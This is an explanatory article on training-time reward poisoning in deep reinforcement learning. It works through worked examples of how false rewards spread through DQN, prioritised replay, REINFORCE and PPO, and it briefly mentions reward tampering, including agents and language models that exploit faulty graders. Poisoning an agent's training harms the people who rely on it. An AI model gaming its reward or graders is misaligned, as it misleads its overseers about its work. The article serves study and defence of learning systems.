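# Training-time reward manipulation in deep reinforcement learning algorithms

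## What it means to manipulate reward during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over many trials, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds neural networks, which let the agent work from raw inputs such as the pixels of a screen. The reward is usually the agent's only information about what its designers want, so anyone who falsifies it during training changes what the agent learns to do, and that change remains when the trained network is used.

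### Rewards, returns and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

A good policy maximises the return, the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

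G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return today. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

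Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over everything random. Because Q* appears on both sides, an algorithm can correct one estimate with the help of another and need not wait for the episode to end. This is bootstrapping. The gap between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

e_t = r_t + γ max_{a′} Q(s_{t+1}, a′) − Q(s_t, a_t)

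Q-learning, the classical algorithm of this kind, moves Q(s_t, a_t) by a fraction α of e_t after every step, where α is the learning rate.

### Three families of algorithms

Value-based methods learn Q-values and derive the policy from them. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The best-known deep version is the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on seven Atari games from screen images and changes in the score. Their agent stored every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which kept the latest million frames. Each update drew 32 transitions from the buffer at random, computed the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, and reduced the squared difference between target and estimate.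 DQN therefore learns off-policy, from data that older versions of the policy produced. The 2015 version added a target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network that supplies the max Q term. This holds the targets fixed for a set number of updates, which, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keeps instabilities from spreading quickly and lowers the risk that the estimates diverge.

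Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The usual example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from data collected by the current policy. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of data. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state, and an action's advantage is the difference between what happened after it and that estimate. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round. After a few passes over the batch, it discards the data and collects more. Rewards are used to compute both the advantages and the critic's training targets.

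Soft actor-critic (SAC) combines an explicit policy, the actor, with a replay buffer. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed the actor to maximise both reward and entropy, a measure of randomness. Entropy appears as a bonus in the critic's target, which *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) gives in simplified form as r_t + γ (Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − log π(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1})). The actor's loss contains no reward term and pulls the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high Q-values, so a false reward can reach the policy only through the critic.

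The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still bases its account of the main algorithm families on DQN, PPO and SAC. Most of the attack experiments also use these algorithms.

### The false reward and the attacker

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses r_t for the reward the environment produces and δ_t for the perturbation the attacker adds, so the agent receives r_t + δ_t. The agent still observes the true states and transitions. The perturbation changes the TD error from e_t to e_t + δ_t. With a learning rate of 0.1, a perturbation of −0.3 leaves one Q-value 0.03 lower than it would otherwise be. The consequences of this small change depend on how the algorithm later uses that Q-value.

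How dangerous a manipulation is depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge, adaptivity and budget, and published attacks differ on all four. Zhang and colleagues study a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the agent to follow a particular policy for as many rounds as possible. The target policy may cover only a few states and leave the agent free elsewhere. An untargeted attacker wants the agent to perform badly. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) measures this by the true reward of the best policy the agent finds at any point in training. This standard is demanding for the attacker, because ruining the final policy doesn't count as success if the agent found a good one earlier.

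A white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and parameters. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker also knows the MDP and sees the agent's full table of Q-values at every step, but does not know future random draws. The black-box attacker of Xu and colleagues observes the current state, action and reward and knows which states and actions are possible. It does not know the algorithm or the environment's dynamics, and it lacks the memory to learn them from past observations. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case, because companies often keep their training algorithms private. White-box results are still useful as a worst case, because a learner that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less knowledge and the same budget.

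In a non-adaptive attack, the reward perturbation δ_t depends only on the current transition. The agent then faces a fixed but incorrect reward function, and a good learning algorithm will learn the wrong task. In an adaptive attack, δ_t also depends on what the agent has learned so far. The same action in the same state can then earn different false rewards at different points in training, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

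Comparisons most often go wrong over the attacker's budget, because papers define it differently. The per-step bound Δ limits the size of any single perturbation, |δ_t| ≤ Δ, and the corruption budget C counts the steps whose reward the attacker alters. Xu and colleagues use both, and in their experiments they also limit the total corruption within an episode. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses C for the sum of the absolute sizes of all changes over the whole of training. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 of 100,000 training steps by 0.3 each. Then Δ is 0.3, the number of altered steps is 1,000, or 1% of training, and the summed change is 300. An attacker who alters every step by 0.003 makes the same summed change with a Δ a hundred times smaller and a hundred times as many altered steps, but the two attacks may not do equal harm.

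### Poisoning, tampering and noise

Reward corruption is any difference between the reward that the agent learns from and the true reward. It can occur without an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so the robot learns to stand there. They model all such corruption as a function that maps the true reward in each state to the observed reward. The agent receives only the observed reward, which many combinations of true reward and corruption could produce.

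Reward poisoning is corruption of the reward that an outside attacker introduces on purpose during training, while reward tampering is corruption that the agent's own actions cause. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "tampering" more narrowly, for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward or feeding it false information. It excludes "gaming" a reward function that works as written, as in the well-known case of a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. The wider sense is more convenient for studying learning algorithms, and it covers both the boat and language models that exploit faults in their graders. In all these cases, the update uses a reward that is too high as it would any other. Unlike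 in poisoning, the false rewards become frequent only once the agent has found the behaviour that triggers them.

Random noise in the reward is a milder problem. If the errors average to zero for every state and action, then r_t + δ_t has the same expectation as r_t, and the Bellman equation has the same solution as before. Learning becomes slower and more erratic, but the optimal policy does not change. Everitt and colleagues draw this distinction in their 2017 paper. Most methods allow for a noisy reward, whereas a corrupt reward may be a biased estimate of the true one, and more data will not remove the bias. If the reward is always too high in one state, for example, the agent will overestimate that state's value however long it trains.

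All three differ from the attacks that fill most of the literature on the security of these systems, which alter what the agent observes. In the survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most attacks perturb states or observations and relatively few touch the reward. The classic observation attack takes a finished policy and changes a few pixels of its input, so that the policy picks a bad action. The policy itself stays as it was, and when the attacker leaves, the agent behaves normally again. A training-time attack on the reward changes the policy, which can then misbehave on perfectly clean inputs. (Backdoor attacks combine the two: they plant a behaviour in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.)

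### Where a false reward can enter

A reward passes through several stages before the algorithm uses it in an update. It starts at a sensor, a simulator or a human rater, and an attacker there needs no access to the training computer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns from the mood of its users' replies. A hostile user answers a friendly greeting with anger, and the system records a negative reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention training on an untrusted simulator. Rewards falsified this early are also the hardest to notice, because they appear in the engineers' training curves and logs too.

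Many systems then rescale the reward, which can greatly change a perturbation made before this stage. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. Under this rule, if an attacker subtracts 40 points from a true reward of 50, the remaining 10 still become 1, so the attack has no effect. But if the attacker adds 0.01 points on a step with no score, the agent receives a reward of 1. The rule in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* clips only values outside the range from −1 to +1, so it would leave the 0.01 unchanged. Some systems normalise rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread. One enormous false reward then inflates the estimate and shrinks the true rewards that follow. A bound Δ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies before or after rescaling.

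Next, off-policy methods write the transition into the replay buffer. A reward falsified at or before this step stays there until newer data overwrite it, and any number of updates may use it in the meantime. PPO does not keep transitions in a long-lived buffer.

The last point at which an attacker can change rewards is just before the update, when the batch has been assembled. The attacker can then see the whole batch and choose all perturbations together. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type and object that the attacker must know the update rule, that the method works only against on-policy learners, and that it fails when the agent updates at every step, since no one can go back and change rewards that the agent has already used. If the learner has a replay buffer, editing one sampled batch would leave the stored copies unchanged.

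### A chain with a way out

A very small task can show the differences between the algorithms. It has three states in a row, s1 → s2 → s3. Leaving s3 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the earlier moves along the chain give no reward. The agent has a choice only at s1, where it can "go" to s2 or "stop" and end the episode with a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The discount factor is 0.9.

To get the agent to stop, the attacker lowers the final reward by 0.3 whenever the agent collects it. In the terms above, this is targeted, non-adaptive poisoning with Δ = 0.3.

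| Q-value | True reward | Final reward lowered by 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last move, from s3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Move from s2 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| "Go" at s1 | 0.81 | 0.567 | 0.243 |
| "Stop" at s1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The agent should go under the true reward, since 0.81 is more than 0.6, but stop under the false one. An agent that stops has learned correctly from the reward it received, but it loses 0.21 of true value in every episode. Any cut larger than about 0.26 would have the same result. Wu and colleagues write that the effects of reward attacks grow exponentially with the number of training episodes, but they cite no measurement of that rate. In this example, the error in the value at s1 settles at 0.243 however long training goes on, rather than growing exponentially. The error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step back from the end.

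The attacker could also have added 0.3 to the guaranteed reward, raising it to 0.9, above the 0.81 for going. That acts directly on the choice at s1, but the attacker would have to change the reward in every episode in which the agent obeys. Lowering the final reward requires a change only when the agent goes. The general attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues likewise leaves the reward untouched whenever the learner does what the attacker wants. The drawback of lowering the final reward is that the false value arrives at the end of the chain, two steps after the decision it should change.

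The table gives the values that learning reaches if it runs long enough and estimates every value accurately. These are the same for every algorithm, except that SAC's entropy bonus shifts them a little, and hardly at all if its weight is small. They don't show how soon after the first false reward the choice at s1 changes, or through which part of each algorithm the change happens.

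## How a false reward changes value-based learning

In DQN, a false reward acts through the target for each transition that the learner draws from the replay buffer:

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q_target(s′, a′)

Q_target is the target network, and if the episode ends at s′, the target is r. A perturbation δ changes only the reward term, from r to r + δ. The loss, the buffer, the target network and the max operator then determine how much δ changes each update, how long it affects training and how far it spreads to the values of earlier states.

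Most of the effects below follow arithmetically from the update rule if we assume, for simplicity, that the network can hold a separate value for each state and action, as a table would. Experiments have measured only some of these effects, mostly in studies where nobody was attacking the reward.

### Averages and clipped errors

DQN minimises the squared difference between y and Q(s, a), which is smallest on average when Q(s, a) equals the mean of its targets. If an attacker subtracts 1 from the reward in 30% of the stored copies of a transition, the estimate settles 0.3 too low, as it would if the attacker subtracted 0.3 from every copy. The first attack has a larger Δ and a smaller C than the second. It also makes learning more erratic, because it scatters the targets with a standard deviation of 0.46.

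In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues limit the effect of large errors in the 2015 version of DQN by clipping the error y − Q(s, a) to between −1 and 1 before using it. This amounts to an absolute-value loss outside that interval. The Huber loss in many later programs has the same effect. A false reward of −50 then changes the estimate no more than one that produces an error of −1.

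Clipping errors greatly reduces the effect of rare, large perturbations. If 1% of the copies carry a perturbation of −50, the mean falls by 0.5. With clipping, the estimate settles where the clipped errors cancel. The false copies contribute 0.01 × 1 downward and the true ones contribute 0.99 times the shift upward, so the shift is only about 0.01. Clipping has no effect on the 30% attack above, because its errors of 0.7 and 0.3 are both inside the interval. It increases the damage when most copies are false: with 60% of the copies at −50, the mean falls by 30, but the clipped estimate falls by 49.3. Clipping also underweights a genuine large reward that arrives once in a hundred tries, so it loses some accuracy when there is no attack.

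### How long the replay buffer keeps a false reward in use

Plain Q-learning uses each reward once, while DQN with the usual settings uses it about eight times, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) notes. The buffer holds a million transitions, and DQN trains on one batch of 32 after every fourth new transition. Each transition therefore stays for 250,000 updates, and each update has a 32-in-a-million chance of drawing it, which gives 8 draws on average. These draws are spread evenly over the transition's stay, so a draw comes on average 500,000 steps after the agent received the reward. The number of draws varies by chance, and Schaul and colleagues observed that some transitions leave the buffer without being replayed and many more wait a long time for their first replay. If the draws are independent, about one transition in 3,000 is never used.

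The agent keeps learning from false rewards after an attack ends because they remain in the replay buffer. If an attacker falsifies every reward in a buffer of one million transitions and then stops, half of the rewards in an average batch are still false after half a million steps, and the last false reward leaves after a million. Clearing the buffer would remove the false data but not the values already learned from them.

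Honest data in the buffer also dilute an attack that starts late. In the chain, the agent prefers "go" until its estimate for the last move has fallen by about 0.26. Each false reward is 0.3 too low, so the estimate falls that far only when false rewards make up more than 86% of the stored last moves. If the buffer starts full of honest transitions, reaching that share takes about 864,000 steps, during which the attacker alters about 283,000 rewards. Plain Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 would switch to "stop" after 48 trips along the chain.

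Recovery is also slow. If the attacker stops as soon as the agent switches, and the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, it reaches the end of the chain in only 5% of its episodes, down from 95%, so true final rewards come in slowly. The oldest entries leave the buffer first, and initially those are the ones with true rewards. If the estimates keep pace with the buffer's contents, the agent keeps making the wrong choice for about another 530,000 steps. These numbers come from a three-state toy example and will differ in a real task. The mechanism requires only a large buffer and a false reward that discourages the agent from collecting the evidence against it.

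Random batches make it harder for an attacker who adapts to the learner to predict its next update. DQN's update depends on which old transitions it happens to draw, so the attacker in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) predicts the update from the most recent transitions instead.

### One copy of the target network for each step back

DQN copies its Q-network into the target network only at intervals, so an update to Q affects the targets with a delay, as Mnih and colleagues note. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each period between copies corresponds to one round of fitted Q-iteration, an older method that solves for all the values with the targets frozen and then recomputes the targets. A change in value can travel back only one step per round.

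In the chain, this means that events happen in a fixed order. The table covers the case where all stored final rewards are already false and each period is long enough for the estimates to reach their targets.

| Period | Last move, from s3 | Move from s2 | "Go" at s1 | Choice at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | go |
| Attack begins, no copy yet | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.81 | go |
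| After one copy | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.81 | go |
| After two copies | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.567 | stop |

The estimate for the last move changes immediately, because its target contains no bootstrapped value. The move from s2 still uses the old value of s3 until the first copy, and "go" at s1 uses the old value of s2 until the second. A decision k steps before the false reward can change only after at least k copies. An engineer watching only the agent's behaviour would see no change during the first two periods, although the estimate at the end of the chain is already wrong by 0.3.

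This delay offers little defence. If copies are 10,000 updates apart, with an update every four steps, two copies take 80,000 steps, far less than the 864,000 that dilution in the buffer can take. The delay also slows recovery, since the true reward needs the same number of copies to travel back after the attack ends. Bista lists stale data as a drawback of replay and lagging targets as a drawback of the target network, and a learner under attack suffers from both.

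With a neural network, the order in the table is less strict. The network uses the same weights for all states, so lowering the value of s3 may also lower that of s2 within the same period if the two states look alike. Mnih and colleagues describe this effect as a source of instability even without false rewards, because an update that raises Q(s_t, a_t) often also raises the values of all actions in the next state, and therefore the target. Freezing the targets prevents this feedback until the network is next copied, but an update to one state can still change the values of others.

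### Why raised and lowered rewards spread differently

The max operator passes back only the value of the best action. We can see how this affects a false reward by adding a state, s0, in front of the chain, with a single unrewarded move to s1. The value of s0 is 0.9 times the larger of the two action values at s1. The next table shows the values the estimates converge to after different manipulations.

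| Manipulation | "Go" at s1 | "Stop" at s1 | Move from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.729 |
| Reward for stopping lowered by 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.729 |
| Reward for stopping raised by 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.729 |
| Reward for stopping raised by 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Final reward lowered by 0.3 | 0.567 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Lowering the reward of an action that the agent already avoids does not change the values of earlier states, however large the cut. Raising the reward does not change them either until the action becomes the best in its state. After that, any further increase also raises the values of earlier states, reduced only by the discount.

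Lowering the value of a state's best action also lowers the values of earlier states, but only until the runner-up becomes the best action. The lower final reward reduces the value of "go" by 0.243, but the best value at s1 falls by only 0.21 because "stop" has a value of 0.6. An attacker therefore has to lower the values of all the good actions in a state to make it look bad from earlier states, but can make it look good by raising just one, limited only by the per-step bound. This asymmetry matters most when there are many actions, because the attacker can raise whichever is easiest to inflate but has to lower every action that is still attractive.

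The two kinds of error also fade differently after the attack. The agent keeps choosing an action whose value was inflated, and the true rewards it now receives lower the estimate. If the attacker stops inflating the reward for "stop", 95% of episodes return the true reward of 0.6. The estimate for a deflated action is corrected only when the agent chooses that action at random. False reductions may therefore spread less far than false bonuses but last longer.

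The table again assumes that each action's value is stored separately. In a network, lowering the value of an action the agent avoids can also lower nearby values through shared weights, including the value of the best action in the same state. A drop in the best action's value does spread to earlier states. The size of this effect depends on the network and the task, so the update rule alone isn't enough to predict it.

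### The same amount added to every reward

Adding the same δ to every reward is an attack that looks harmless in theory. In a continuing task, which has no end, every return grows by δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the value used in the 2015 DQN, this is 100δ. All the actions in a state gain the same amount, so their ranking and the best policy stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack within the per-step bound can push the values further in the long run than a constant perturbation of size Δ, even though that perturbation leaves the best policy unchanged.

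However, the agent still has to learn the new values, and it can learn them badly. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a loop, where one move earns a reward of 3 and the others earn nothing. At γ = 0.99, the state values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Choosing actions depends on differences of about 2 between values that are all near 100. If an attacker adds 1 to every reward, the values rise to around 200 but the differences stay the same, so an estimation error of 1% is as large as the difference between the best and worst states.

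Naik and colleagues report that standard methods perform much worse when a problem's rewards shift by a constant. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found the same with larger networks, on continuing versions of Atari games and simulated robots. DQN, SAC, PPO and two other actor-critic methods, DDPG and TD3, all performed poorly when the same offset was added to every reward. Both groups studied offsets as a feature of the task, not as an attack, but the update is the same. Both also found that reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, remedies the problem. In Wan and colleagues' tests, algorithms with centring were insensitive to offsets. Centring can't remove a perturbation that differs between states, because it subtracts the same number everywhere.

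The sign of the offset matters too. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that shifting all rewards is equivalent to starting the Q-network from different values. A new network outputs values near zero. With a shift of +0.1 and γ = 0.99, the correct values are all 10 higher, so every untried action looks 10 worse than it is, and the agent tends to stay with what it has already tried. A negative shift makes untried actions look better than they are, so the agent explores them. In the paper's grid world, where the only reward was at the goal, a negative shift greatly sped up Q-learning. An attacker who shifts every reward by a constant might therefore help the learner if the shift is negative and the task is hard to explore.

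That result depends on the formula δ/(1 − γ), which assumes that rewards never end. Wan and colleagues state that adding the same offset to every reward changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks. Over an episode of n steps, the offset adds δ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, an amount that grows in magnitude with n. If episodes end at the goal, a positive offset therefore encourages the agent to delay reaching it, while a negative offset penalizes each step and encourages the agent to finish early.

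In the chain, "go" takes three steps and "stop" takes one. With an offset of δ per step, their values are 0.81 + 2.71δ and 0.6 + δ, so the agent chooses "stop" once δ is below about −0.123. An attacker who alters only the final reward must cut it by 0.26, more than twice as much, so the offset needs a much smaller Δ. But the offset changes the reward at every step, totals 0.37 over the full chain, and continues even when the agent chooses "stop," as the attacker wants.

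A positive offset could keep the agent from ever finishing. Suppose the agent could also wait at s1 for no reward other than the offset δ. Waiting forever would then be worth 10δ, which is more than going is worth if δ is above 0.111.

Reward clipping can distort the ranking of actions in continuing tasks as well. In a game with whole-number scores, adding 0.01 to every reward before DQN's clipping makes an idle step earn 1, the same as a scoring step. The agent still has a reason to avoid losing points but none to win them. The milder rule, which only cuts off values beyond ±1, does less damage. With an offset of 0.5, an idle step earns 0.5 and a scoring step earns 1, so half of the difference remains. Both rules also limit the effect of a single false reward, since the reward that reaches the learner can change by at most 2.

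### Double, dueling and multi-step versions

Later versions of DQN change the target, the network or which transitions the algorithm trains on. These changes were meant to make learning from true rewards faster and more accurate, and their effects on learning from false rewards are unintended.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver published in 2016, deals with a bias in the max operator. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and random errors make each estimate either +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 although the true value is 0. Reward noise that averages to zero can therefore inflate the targets as long as the estimates are still rough. Double DQN selects the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. In the notation above, the target that Schaul and colleagues use is

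y = r + γ Q_target(s′, argmax_a Q(s′, a))

where argmax_a picks out the action with the highest current estimate. A lucky error in one network then no longer both selects the action and sets its value.

Double DQN does not correct a consistent false reward, because both networks learn it from the same buffer. Once the networks agree, it reaches the same false values as DQN, so the two algorithms differ only during the transition. Suppose the reward for stopping is raised to 0.9 in the chain with s0 in front. Before the current network is next copied to the target network, it already prefers "stop", but the target network still values stopping at 0.6, so the false reward at first lowers the target for s0 from 0.729 to 0.54. After the copy, the target rises to 0.81.

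The dueling architecture, which Wang, de Freitas and Lanctot introduced in 2015, splits the network's output into a value for the state and an advantage for each action, usually with the average advantage subtracted. The sum is still a Q-value, so the targets and their final solution don't change. But updating one action's Q-value now also changes the others, because all actions in a state share the same state value. With two actions, an update that can change both outputs and lowers one Q-value by 0.3 also lowers the other by 0.1. With four actions, the same 0.3 drop lowers each of the other three by about 0.13. A false reward on an avoided action therefore also changes the best action's Q-value, until data with true rewards for the best action correct it. An offset common to all rewards is easier to learn with this design, since the network can store it once in the state value instead of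 learning it for each action.

Multi-step targets change much more. Here the learner adds up n actual rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ max_{a′} Q_target(s_{t+n}, a′)

A false reward now appears directly in the targets of up to n successive decisions. With n = 3, the target for "go" in the chain contains the final reward, so the value of going drops to 0.567 without any weights being copied to the target network. In general, a false reward affects a decision k steps earlier after k/n copies, rounded down, instead of k.

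The max operator also gives less protection with multi-step returns, because they include rewards for the actions the agent actually took, even random ones. Suppose the agent makes a good move and then, at random, a bad one on which the attacker has placed a large penalty. One-step DQN applies the penalty only to the bad move, but multi-step DQN without a correction for random moves also counts it against the good one. An attacker could therefore lower the value of earlier decisions by penalizing actions that the agent almost never chooses on purpose, though each penalty would count only when exploration leads to it.

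### When large errors are replayed more often

Prioritised replay bears most directly on poisoning because it selects transitions by their TD error, which a false reward changes. "Prioritized Experience Replay" (Schaul et al.) draws each transition with a probability proportional to the size of its last TD error, raised to a power of about 0.6. An error ten times as large therefore means about four times as many draws. New transitions enter with the highest priority, so the learner sees each of them at least once. A false reward that contradicts what the agent has learned produces a large error, so the learner soon draws that transition again.

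Schaul and colleagues tested prioritised replay with true rewards on a task much like the chain, where one wrong action ends the episode and only reaching the far end gives a reward. They filled the buffer with failures and a single success, and prioritised replay learned the correct values with far fewer updates than uniform replay. The method doesn't depend on whether the reward is true, so it should carry a rare false reward back along the chain just as efficiently, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't test an attack.

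The long-run effect depends on how consistently the attacker changes the reward. If the attacker lowers a transition's reward by 0.3 every time, the estimate adapts, the TD error vanishes and the extra replays stop. If only some copies of the transition carry a false reward, no estimate fits them all, and the rare copies keep the largest errors. For example, if 1% of a transition's copies have their reward lowered by 1, uniform replay yields an estimate 0.01 too low.

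Prioritised replay would pull the estimate lower, but the method includes a correction that gives frequently drawn transitions less weight. "Prioritized Experience Replay" (Schaul et al.) starts with a partial correction, with an exponent of 0.4, and increases it to a full one by the end of training. With the partial correction, the estimate would settle about 0.033 too low, more than three times the error under uniform replay. With the full correction, the error returns to 0.01. Under this schedule, an attacker who can make only a few changes would therefore have more effect early in training.

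Schaul and colleagues warn that the TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy. They expected a second version, which uses only the rank of each error, not its size, to be more robust to outliers. The two versions performed about equally well, and Schaul and colleagues suspect that DQN's clipping of rewards and errors had already removed the outliers. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) also finds that prioritisation can be problematic when neural networks learn from noisy targets. It tests a version that replaces each sample's error with an estimate of the average error in that state. With such priorities, an occasional false reward would lose most of its extra replays, because the true rewards around it would offset it in the average. It would still be replayed as often as an ordinary sample, so the bias of 0.01 would remain.

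## How a false reward changes policy-gradient and actor-critic learning

DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a false reward can change its behaviour only by first changing the Q-values. REINFORCE and PPO adjust action probabilities directly, and rewards enter that update. DDPG, TD3 and SAC also train an explicit policy, but rewards affect it only through the critic. The same attack therefore changes behaviour sooner in some of these algorithms than in others, and the effects that remain after it ends also differ. As with DQN, most of these effects follow from the update rules. The papers that introduced the algorithms tested them only with true rewards.

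### False returns in REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent plays whole episodes with its current policy and then moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

g = Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

averaged over the episodes in the batch. The gradient of log π points towards parameters that make the action a_t more likely, and the return G_t determines how strongly the update pushes that way. A perturbation δ_t changes G_t by δ_t, the return one step earlier by γδ_t, and so on back to the start of the episode. It therefore enters the term of every earlier action in the episode at once, without any value estimates to carry it back.

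In the chain, the return that REINFORCE uses at s1 falls from 0.81 to 0.567 in the first episode in which the attacker lowers the final reward by 0.3. DQN's estimate falls that far only after two target-network updates, and only once false rewards have displaced most of the true ones in its buffer. REINFORCE has no buffer, so if the attacker falsifies every final reward in one batch, the next update favours "stop" on average.

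The behaviour itself changes more gradually. Let p be the probability of going at s1, and let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The agent goes with probability p, which contributes (1 − p) G_go to the update, and stops with probability 1 − p, which contributes −p G_stop. The average update is therefore

p(1 − p)(G_go − G_stop)

The difference in brackets is 0.21 under the true reward and −0.033 under the false one. The false reward therefore reverses the direction of the updates immediately, but makes them less than one-sixth as large. An agent that rose from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 on true rewards would need about 6.4 times as many updates to fall back to 0.5 under the attack.

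The attack's effect on DQN depends only on whether the estimate for "go" drops below 0.6, but its effect on REINFORCE also depends on how far below. If the attacker cuts the final reward by 0.5 instead of 0.3, the difference becomes −0.195, and the reversal takes only slightly longer than the original learning.

### How far back an advantage estimate carries the false reward

Returns vary a lot from episode to episode, so REINFORCE learns slowly. PPO replaces the return with an estimate of the advantage, which relies partly on the critic's value V(s). The critic's TD error is

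e_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the TD errors of the current step and all later ones:

A_t = Σ_l (γλ)^l e_{t+l}

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and A_t equals G_t − V(s_t), the actual return minus the critic's estimate. At λ = 0, only e_t remains, so the critic estimates everything beyond the next state. PPO still uses this estimator in practice, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

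A false reward l steps after an action changes that action's advantage by (γλ)^l δ if the critic has not changed yet. The table shows the result for the chain in the first batch of the attack, when the critic is still correct for the true reward.

| λ | Change in the advantage of "go" at s1 | "Go" minus "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.243 | −0.033 |
| 0.95 | −0.219 | −0.009 |
| 0.9 | −0.197 | 0.013 |
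| 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the first batch just barely favours stopping. Below about 0.93, it still favours going.

The critic cannot reduce this first effect, because Schulman and colleagues update the policy with the old critic and refit the critic afterwards. They chose this order because refitting first would bias the gradient. If the critic fitted the batch perfectly, there would be no TD errors and the policy would not change. The whole difference of −0.3 between the false reward and the old estimate therefore goes into the policy update.

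Refitting the critic then spreads the false reward's effect to decisions it did not affect in the first batch. If the critic is trained on complete returns, as in the 2015 paper, V(s2) falls to 0.63 after one good fit, and even an agent with λ = 0 favours stopping in the second batch. With one-step targets, the change in value reaches s3 first and then s2, and the agent favours stopping in the third batch.

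The critic matters more in longer tasks because almost all of a false reward's effect on distant earlier decisions has to pass through it. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the direct influence of a false reward halves about every 11 steps back. For a decision 100 steps earlier, a false reward of δ changes the discounted return by 0.37δ, but only 0.002δ reaches the decision directly.

A high λ lets a false reward affect the policy sooner, but it reduces the later harm from errors left in the critic. Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic does not bias the gradient estimate at λ = 1, but does at lower values. They got their best results on simulated robots with λ between about 0.9 and 0.99. At those settings, a false reward affects nearby decisions directly and distant ones through the critic.

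### What a baseline absorbs

Subtracting V(s_t) from the return doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and a number that multiplies all of those gradients equally cancels out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same argument for any baseline that depends only on the state. A false reward that adds the same amount to the return of every action in a state therefore doesn't change the average update there, with or without a baseline.

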